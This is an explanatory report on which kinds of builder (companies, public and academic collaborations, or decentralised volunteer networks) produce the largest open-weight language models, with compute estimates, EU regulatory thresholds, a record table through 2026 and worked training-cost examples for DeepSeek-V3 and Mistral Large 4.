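# Who will build the largest open AI models: companies, national and academic collaborations, or decentralised training

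## What is a very large open model, and who could build one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Most of the well-known ones are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Companies, universities, research institutes and groups of volunteers all publish such models. Larger models take more computing power to train, and few organisations own enough for the largest. Three kinds of builder might obtain it: companies, publicly funded or academic collaborations, and networks of contributors who pool their computers over the internet. Governments can help or hinder all three, since they can limit the publication of models and the supply of chips.

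### Weights, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one step of the calculation affects the next, and people use the two words interchangeably. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. Given a string of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is.

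A model starts with random weights, so its output is random too. Pre-training improves the weights through a repeated cycle, which *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, describes: the chips process a batch of text scraped from the internet, adjust the weights so that the model fits the batch slightly better, and send the change to all the other chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 such updates. Because the chips have to exchange so much data so often, developers have traditionally put them in one building.

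Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, adjusts it to human ratings, or has it attempt many problems and reinforces the attempts that score well. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with developers from 14 open projects, describes pre-training as the most resource-intensive stage.

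One party can pre-train a model and another can post-train it, so who "built" the model can depend on which stage is meant. AI Singapore, a public research institute, pre-trained the first version of its SEA-LION model but based later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 computers for INTELLECT-2, but used them to post-train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Neither case is evidence that a public institute or a network of computers connected over the internet can pre-train at the same scale as the firms whose models they started from. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

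### Total parameters, active parameters and training compute

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, each layer holds several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. That works out to roughly 5.7 billion parameters for each expert, counted across all layers, and under 2 billion that every token uses.

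Mixtral saves arithmetic but not memory. Each token needs about as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model of 13 billion parameters, yet according to the guide, Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2, a dense model with 70 billion. All 47 billion of Mixtral's parameters still have to be loaded into memory, which takes about 94 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a home graphics card can hold.

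Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of each training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice that. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the approximation to a study by OpenAI researchers from 2020. Both that paper and *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) use active parameters for mixtures of experts.

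Prime Intellect and its contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a dense model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. A model of Mixtral's shape would need 7.8 × 10²² FLOP for the same number of tokens, based on its active parameters. Using its total parameters by mistake would give 2.8 × 10²³, more than three times too much.

A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, within an error margin of 30%. In one example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

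The simple formula covers pre-training and becomes less reliable as developers put more effort into post-training, where a model may generate huge amounts of text that never becomes training data. The Commission counts the computing used to generate privately held synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. It does not count the computing used to train the parent model of a distilled model. A distilled model can therefore appear to have needed little computing even though it depends on another developer's very large training run.

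### What "largest" can mean

People rank models by total parameters, training compute or capability, and the three rankings differ. Total parameters are the easiest to check, since anyone who downloads the weights can count them, and they determine how much memory a user needs. Compute is a better measure of what the builder had to spend. In the Commission's annex, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train (1.3 × 10²³ FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10²² FLOP), because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

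Capability, meaning how well a model does on tests, also depends on data and method. On Epoch AI's capability index, INTELLECT-1 scores about the same as an Alibaba coding model that has only 1.5 billion parameters and took a similar amount of compute to train. INTELLECT-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters, with no visible gain in capability. A record in total parameters is therefore the weakest of the three claims, since a builder can raise the count by adding experts without a matching rise in compute. Because the largest model may not be the most capable, the open frontier, meaning the largest or most capable open-weight models at a given date, may consist of several models at once.

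There is no agreed size at which a model becomes "very large". The closest thing to an official threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 was trained with less than 1/160 of the threshold compute.

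### Open-weight and fully open

A fully open model is released with its training data, code and method as well as its weights, so that others can check how it was made and, if they have the chips, repeat the work. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, did this with its Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI does it with OLMo. Most of the powerful open models are open-weight only. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) complain that the companies behind these models still largely fail to give details of training data and compute budgets. Outsiders then have to estimate the compute.

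"Open source" is a messier term, and developers often use it for marketing. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* reserves "Open Source weights" for those released with their code and "data information", which can be less than the data itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model qualifies for lighter duties under EU law if its licence allows free use, modification and distribution without monetisation and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data. Meta's Llama models are open-weight under a licence that Tan and colleagues call restrictive and revocable, so they meet the loosest of these standards but not the strictest.

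Weights are also what Tan and colleagues call "inert" until someone supplies chips to run them and the tools and interfaces that make them useful. For the largest models, a hosting firm usually supplies these, even when the weights are free to download.

### Three routes

The routes differ in who holds the money, the chips and the final say.

| | Company route | Public route | Decentralised route |
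|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The firm, from revenue or investors' money | Mostly taxpayers, through grants or time on public computers | Contributors, for their own machines; often investors, for the organisers |
| Who owns the chips | The firm, or a cloud company that rents to it | A state, a university or a public computing centre | Many separate contributors |
| Who decides on release | The firm's management | The participating institutions, within the terms of their funding | The organiser, or rules built into the network |
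| Who answers to the law | The firm | Usually the coordinating institution | The organiser, if there is one |

Meta or any other company can stop publishing models, or attach harsher terms to the next one, without asking the people who rely on them. This is a large part of Tan and colleagues' case for public alternatives. They list four ways in which governments already provide AI, but only two fit the public route neatly: academic and civic bodies developing systems together, and direct provision by the state, as with Sweden's GPT-SW3. In the other two, the government pays private labs to deliver models and computing power, or keeps close control over nominally private companies. A firm is then still the builder, even if the government funds the model or has the final say on its release.

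Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that decentralised training start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital. That money pays for staff and software, while other people own and pay for much of the hardware.

Legal responsibility for a model is clearest in EU law. The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning the person, company or public authority that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a developer who uploads weights to somebody else's repository remains the provider. If a consortium or collaboration has a model developed, the provider is usually its coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. This approach depends on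 there being someone to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues point out that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the computers organise the work among themselves, would have nobody obvious to hold accountable, although no training network was fully peer-to-peer when they wrote.

### Decentralised training is not multi-site training

A single organisation can also spread a training run across its own linked data centres, usually because no one location can supply enough electricity. This is called multi-site training. In decentralised training, many separate parties contribute computers over the internet. The two approaches share some of the same mathematics but differ in who owns the computers and what cables connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a company network of 23 sites whose private fibre links would each carry 6 petabits per second.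 That is a hundred million times the upload speed of a typical home connection, which is about 60 megabits per second.

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" inconsistently. "Distributed training" originally meant any training on more than one chip, which today covers every large model, but many writers now use it for both multi-site and decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues want to keep "distributed" for the multi-site case, such as GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for the community case, such as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's article on the 23 sites, however, calls the company network "decentralized". So a headline about a giant decentralised run may concern one of the richest firms in the world, in which case it is little evidence of what volunteers could do.

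Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training without a central coordinator. This is too strict for existing projects, including their own example, because a start-up has generally organised the training run. It is more practical to define decentralised training by who owns the computers.

### Mixed cases

Many projects combine these routes. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, is the best-known case of a company working on a public supercomputer. Hugging Face, the firm that runs the main website for sharing models, coordinated the project, and the French state subsidised its time on the Jean Zay machine. BLOOM therefore belongs to the public route in its funding and hardware, though its coordination leans towards the company route. Linåker and colleagues report more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations, but the training was not decentralised, because the chips were in one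 public computing centre.

A consortium of firms would count as the company route if its members fund the work and own or rent the chips. It is closer to the public route the more it relies on grants and universities. One example is OpenGPT-X, the research consortium behind the Teuken models, whose members include Germany's Fraunhofer institutes.

Pluralis Research, a start-up, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters through a volunteer network. This counts as decentralised because the training used volunteers' hardware, regardless of the organiser's legal form. A start-up can also switch routes from one model to the next. Prime Intellect trained earlier models over the internet but trained their successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

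### Two kinds of restriction

National governments, the EU and individual US states can all restrict these builders through release controls or compute controls. Release controls are rules on publishing or transferring model weights. They might ban publication, require a licence for it, or attach duties to it, such as safety tests. They take effect when a model is finished or nearly so, and apply to whoever the law treats as its provider. Compute controls are rules on buying, renting or using AI chips, such as limits on chip exports. They take effect before training starts and apply to whoever needs the hardware. In decentralised training, that may be thousands of people who already own it.

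## Who has built the largest open models so far?

Companies have built the largest open models since March 2024. Kimi K3, a mixture of experts from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has the most total parameters of these. The page that accompanies its weights, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Training it probably took less compute than training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two years earlier. Neither model is fully open, and the largest fully open model comes from a university in Abu Dhabi.

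The table lists each model that has held the record for total parameters, plus Llama 3.1 405B and the other main releases of 2026. Where the developer has published the number of training tokens, the compute estimate is 6 × active parameters × tokens. A dash marks a value that is not established.

| Weights out | Model | Builder and route | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence and openness |
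|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners; public | 176 billion / all | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Licence limits some uses; code and part of the data public |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute; public | 180 billion / all | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Own licence, limits hosting; open-weight |
| Mar 2024 | Grok-1 | xAI; company | 314 billion / 79 billion | undisclosed | – | Apache 2.0; open-weight |
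| Apr 2024 | Arctic | Snowflake; company | 480 billion / 17 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | Apache 2.0; open-weight |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta; company | 405 billion / all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama licence; open-weight |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek; company | 671 billion / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Own licence; open-weight |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI; company | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Modified MIT; open-weight |
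| 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek; company | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | – | – | Open-weight |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia; company | 550 billion / – | – | – | Open-weight, with much of the data |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI; company | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | – | at most about 2 × 10²⁵ | Kimi K3 License; weights and code, no data |
| promised Jul 2026 | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba; company | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | – | at most about 2 × 10²⁵ | Open-weight, if released as promised |
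| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral; company | 1 trillion / 52 billion | – | – | Open-weight |
| Nov 2026 | K2-Horizon | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI; public | 375 billion / 23 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Apache 2.0; fully open |

The Grok-1 figures come from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a personal web page on flagship open models. The Kimi K2 figures come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and the V4-Pro figures from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article.

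Two entries are given as "at most about 2 × 10²⁵" because the source does not name the models the figure belongs to. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites Epoch AI for that figure as the compute of the largest Chinese training runs up to 20 October 2026. If Kimi K3 is one of those models, the formula implies that Moonshot trained it on about 32 trillion tokens.

The table leaves out purely experimental models, such as Google's Switch-C. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and its weights have been public since 2022, but it was built to test the mixture-of-experts design and is not suited to use as an assistant.

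### How long each route held the record

For 20 months, the largest open model by total parameters came from a public project. BLOOM was the largest from July 2022 to September 2023, and Falcon 180B was the largest for the next six months. Falcon's developer belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, but it trained the model on chips rented from Amazon.

Companies have held the record ever since, a total of 33 months by December 2026. Before Kimi K3, none of their models kept it for a full year. Grok-1 lost it after about five weeks, Arctic after eight months and DeepSeek-V3 after less than seven months. Kimi K2 lost it before July 2026. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that by then the largest Chinese open models were V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. Chinese firms took the record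 from American firms in December 2024 and have held it since.

No decentralised project has ever held it. INTELLECT-1 came more than two years after BLOOM and used less than a sixth of its compute.

### Has anything overtaken Kimi K3?

Probably no open model is larger than Moonshot's K3, although two Chinese companies have announced models of about the same size. In July 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese firm MiniMax was preparing an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters for the third quarter. That would have been a record on the day of the article, but the following week Moonshot unveiled K3, which is slightly larger. MiniMax did not release its model in the third quarter. On 23 October it published the weights of M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the planned size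 (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026).

Moonshot is the company most likely to replace its own Kimi K3 as the largest open model. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release*, which gives the size as 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot itself calls the model "3T-class" and describes it as an upgrade of K3 with much more computing in post-training. The 3 trillion is therefore probably K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up, in which case the new model would only match the record.

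It is less clear whether Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen3.8. In late July, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Alibaba would soon publish them. ChinaTalk's October list of Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters has separate entries for "Qwen 3.8 Max" and "Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B". The second name follows the pattern of Alibaba's earlier open models, such as Qwen3 235B A22B. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) pointed out that Alibaba kept the earlier Qwen3-Max closed. The names therefore suggest that an open version of Qwen3.8 exists, but this is weak evidence. Either way, Qwen3.8 is smaller than K3.

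### The ranking by compute

Llama 3.1 405B ranks first on both active parameters and training compute. It is a dense model with almost four times as many active parameters as K3, and its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly twice Epoch's figure for the largest Chinese runs. Mistral Large 4 is very unlikely to have used more compute, because with 52 billion active parameters it would have needed about 120 trillion training tokens to match Llama, and the highest token count in the table is 17 trillion. The ranking would change if xAI published Grok 3, as Elon Musk promised in 2025, because estimates of that model's training compute are more than ten times Llama's.

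A model's total parameter count can be a poor guide to the compute used to train it. Arctic had 2.7 times as many parameters as BLOOM and held the record for eight months, but Snowflake used slightly less compute to train it than BLOOM had taken two years earlier.

*On Kimi K3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to count active parameters instead. A developer who spends compute optimally increases the number of training tokens D in proportion to the number of active parameters N. Compute is 6 × N × D, so it grows with the square of N, and doubling the active parameters takes four times the compute. According to the post, K3's sparse design makes its compute six times as effective, which is equivalent to having about 2.5 times as many active parameters (the square root of six). Starting from 65 billion active parameters, this gives an effective 160 billion. The starting figure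 is too low, since Moonshot gives 104 billion, which raises the result to about 255 billion, still well below Llama's 405 billion. But K3 is far more capable than Llama, so the adjustment misses much of what two years of better data and training methods have added.

Estimates put the largest closed training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the largest Chinese runs and 13 times Llama 3.1 405B. That is the usual figure for xAI's Grok 4, which dates from 2025, so the gap may have widened since. The figure is rough because closed developers seldom publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute.

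### The ranking by capability

Xinhua reported that K3, when it came out, ranked third on the index of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, ranked the three in the same order in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

On other tests, K3 does not even lead the open models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces Mistral's chart of scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. K3 scores 21%, against 41% for Mistral Large 4 and 40% for GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai. Mistral's model has about a third of K3's total parameters and half its active parameters.

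Post-training seems to account for much of the difference. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning took Mistral Large 4 from 28% to 41%, and Moonshot claims 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on the same benchmark. Neither company needed a bigger model to get its gains. The companies chose and published these figures themselves and may have tested under different conditions, so I would not rank K3.1 Pro above Mistral's model from them alone.

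### How far open models trail closed ones

In the latest general estimate, published in May before K3 was released, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months and 7 points.

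The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 is the best open model. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

All of these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains the method, which compares an open model's score with the first closed model that reached it. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach that score.

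Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. The post also notes that some of the extra gap could come from hosting. People who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting firms to keep their questions secret, and those firms may serve a degraded version of the model.

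Even eight months is a short lag for a 25-fold difference in compute. Open developers can copy published methods and distil stronger models, and they also find their own ways to use less compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* cites Moonshot's claim that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did.

### The largest fully open model

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion total parameters, more than twice as many as BLOOM. The university published the weights, checkpoints from every stage, the training code and logs, and 21.6 terabytes of data. For mid-training and post-training, it released the pipelines that regenerate the data. Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger but does not quite qualify as fully open, because Nvidia's policy for the Nemotron 3 family is to publish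 only the data it has the right to redistribute. K3 is further from qualifying. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release the datasets.

Among fully open models too, the largest by training compute is not the largest by parameter count. The 375-billion-parameter model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. The dense 32-billion-parameter model from the same university took twice that, because all its parameters are active and it was trained on 22 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Apertus, a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took more than either, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate K2-Horizon's roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which might narrow the difference. The largest fully open model by either measure came from the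 public route.

### Each route's share of open releases

Public institutions account for a much larger share of all open models than of the largest ones. *The role of Big Tech in open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2025) found that academic institutions had contributed nearly a third of the models in the European Open Source AI Index. Chinese and American Big Tech together had contributed over a quarter, which leaves roughly two-fifths for smaller firms and other bodies. American models made up nearly 40% of the index, Chinese models more than 30% and European models 12.5%.

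When Blankvoort looked only at the latest models, the academic share fell well behind. The analysis also counts small and giant models equally, assumes the index is representative, and has no category for decentralised projects. Understanding AI's guide to the leading open developers at the end of 2025 is more selective. Its introduction names a dozen, all companies except the Allen Institute for AI.

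Chinese companies also have a large share of downloads, which measure use rather than releases. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of a year's downloads.

### What the record can predict

The record for total parameters has changed hands five times since Grok-1, each time going to a company. The type of builder is therefore a better guide to who will set the next record than the identity of the current holder.

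Public builders held the record for 20 months, but that is little guide to their chances now. BLOOM took the record with 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest Chinese runs use about 50 times as much. Public builders have also increased their compute, but Apertus used only about 16 times as much as BLOOM.

Holding a record also doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish its next model. Meta set the compute record for open models in July 2024, and apparently no open model has beaten it in more than two years, although closed models have been trained with far more compute. Governments may also affect which models are published. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the core technology, including weights, of models with 2 trillion parameters or more. ChinaTalk reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not apply to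 K3 but could apply to a successor.

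## What does it take to train a very large open model?

Training a very large open model takes thousands of recent AI chips, wired together and running for two months or more, along with trillions of tokens of text and a large research team. For example, the final training run of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, would cost about $23 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Buying and housing the chips would cost about $240 million, and the research behind the run probably cost more than the run itself.

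### Chips

Most open models train on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. Each GPU adds memory and speed, and the memory that training needs sets the minimum number of GPUs. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, enough to fill 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece. Training also needs room for the proposed change to each parameter, running averages of past changes, and the intermediate results of every layer, which brings the total to tens of terabytes. Moonshot AI wrote software that keeps each intermediate result on the GPU, moves it to ordinary memory, compresses it, or discards it and recalculates it later.

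In practice, the number of chips needed depends on how quickly training must finish. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could hold a model like K3 in memory, but at 35% of their peak speed they would need almost two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the upper estimate for K3. Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and methods go out of date. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs for around two months to train Llama 3.1 405B.

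A recent GPU costs about $60,000 installed. IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips near Paris, or $60,000 each if the loan covered everything. The prices in Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt training run add up to about $66,000 per GPU. A rack of 72 GPUs costs about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU, and the data centre adds roughly $24,000 for each.

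Developers also wait a long time between raising money and having working chips. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, but the computing power it bought with that money was still a few weeks from delivery in October 2026, its chief scientist Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. A developer that raises money today may therefore be planning for a model that comes out more than a year from now.

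### Fast links between the chips

Thousands of GPUs are only useful for a large training run if they can exchange data quickly. Developers divide the work between them in four main ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different share of the text. The groups have to exchange data once per weight update.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs, which pass their results along the line.
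- Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications.
- Expert parallelism, for mixtures of experts, puts different experts on different GPUs. In every layer, each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back.

Large runs combine several of these. Falcon 180B's training used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that developers use it only over very fast connections, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for it.

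Even the best links limit how far training can scale efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that in a three-month run of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, GPUs would spend more time moving data than calculating. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so this limit is not what holds open developers back today.

### Data

Recent open models have mostly used between 8 and 18 trillion training tokens. SK Telecom used about 8.5 trillion for a model with 688 billion total parameters, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The much smaller model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which has 3 billion active parameters, was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in its main stage.

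Developers collect more text than they use. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a South Korean team started with 20 trillion tokens and cut them to 10 trillion, selecting for quality and rarity. The order of the text matters too. AliceAI-Foundation's developers began with passages of about 8,000 tokens and moved on to 32,000 and then 262,000, because long passages take more computation to process and the model can learn most of the language from short ones. The two stages with longer passages used only 290 billion tokens. A final stage of 280 billion tokens taught reasoning and tool use.

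Developers would need far fewer tokens if they only wanted the best model for a given amount of training compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law for dense models, that takes about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 1 trillion for a model with 49 billion parameters. Developers use many more because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Post-training

Post-training used to take a tiny share of training compute. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours for it, or 0.2% of the total.

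Training a very large open model now takes much more work than it used to. Moonshot AI first showed K3 examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, which differed in subject area and in how long they reasoned, and finally trained a single model to imitate them. Solar Open 2's developers did the same with twelve specialists. Mistral built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments, where the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and computer security.

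Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the October preview. If this used all 4,000 of Mistral's GPUs, it took 2 million GPU-hours, about a third as many as the original two months.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the GPUs spend much of that time reading weights from memory instead of calculating. But many separate groups of GPUs can generate attempts at once, so reinforcement learning depends less on fast links between GPUs.

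### The final run and the whole programme

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a published training cost. DeepSeek's report gives these figures for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
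| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek wrote, although many news reports presented it as the cost of developing the model. It also leaves out salaries, and the $2 is an assumed rental price. The cluster's 2,048 GPUs would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy.

The missing experiments are necessary. Before a developer commits to a long run, it trains many small models to compare designs and predict how a large one will behave. SK Telecom used such predictions to plan A.X K2 within a fixed compute budget, and AliceAI-Foundation's developers ran experiments to choose the settings for its training stages.

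Large runs can also fail. The model's error sometimes jumps suddenly (a loss spike), and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat days of training. Moonshot changed its training algorithm to prevent this, and reports in *Kimi K2* that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. The GPU-hours of the final run don't include the experiments needed to find such a fix.

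AI developers rarely disclose how much they spend on experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and experiments and much less on final training runs. OpenAI works on many products at once, so a firm that concentrates on one model may spend a smaller share on research and experiments.

Staff are another large expense. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Lample's science team at Mistral has grown from three people to about 300. If each person costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, the team would cost $90 million a year, about four times the rent for Large 4's two-month run. A 2024 Epoch AI study put staff at 29% to 49% of the development cost of several well-known large models.

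Even the cost of K3's final training run is uncertain, because Moonshot AI has not disclosed the number or type of chips, the GPU-hours or the number of training tokens. If K3 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100-class chips at 35% of peak speed, it needed about 16 million GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $32 million, nearly six times the published figure for V3.

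### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

Mistral told journalists that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs over roughly two months. Its announcement gives 3,800 GPUs, as Computertrends reports in *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. The two figures differ by only 5%, which is close enough for a rough calculation.

Each GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 60 days is 5.2 million seconds. Assuming that the GPUs averaged 35% of their peak speed:

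4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation of 35% seems reasonable because DeepSeek-V3's pre-training reached about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek did much of this in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the theoretical peak, so switching to 8-bit would not necessarily have taken Mistral much above 35% of the 16-bit peak.

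The result can be checked against C ≈ 6 × N × D. With the 49 billion active parameters that Mistral first announced, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for 62 trillion training tokens. With the 52 billion on the final model card, it would be enough for 58 trillion. Both figures are more than three times the number of tokens that AliceAI-Foundation's developers used. Even Meta's much larger Llama 4 Behemoth used a little over 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI.

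Mistral therefore probably used much less for pre-training than the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP the cluster could have done in the time. Pre-training on 17.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of that capacity. Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about half of it.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for the rest. The formula does not count it, and Mistral credits it with much of the model's performance. Some of the GPUs may also have been running experiments, generating synthetic data or sitting idle after a fault. The average speed may have been below 35%, because mixtures of experts need so much communication. Mistral has not published a breakdown, so 1.8 × 10²⁵ is best treated as an upper estimate for the preview version.

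The uncertainty matters legally because Large 4 could be on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that the company's documents do not show how the model is classified.

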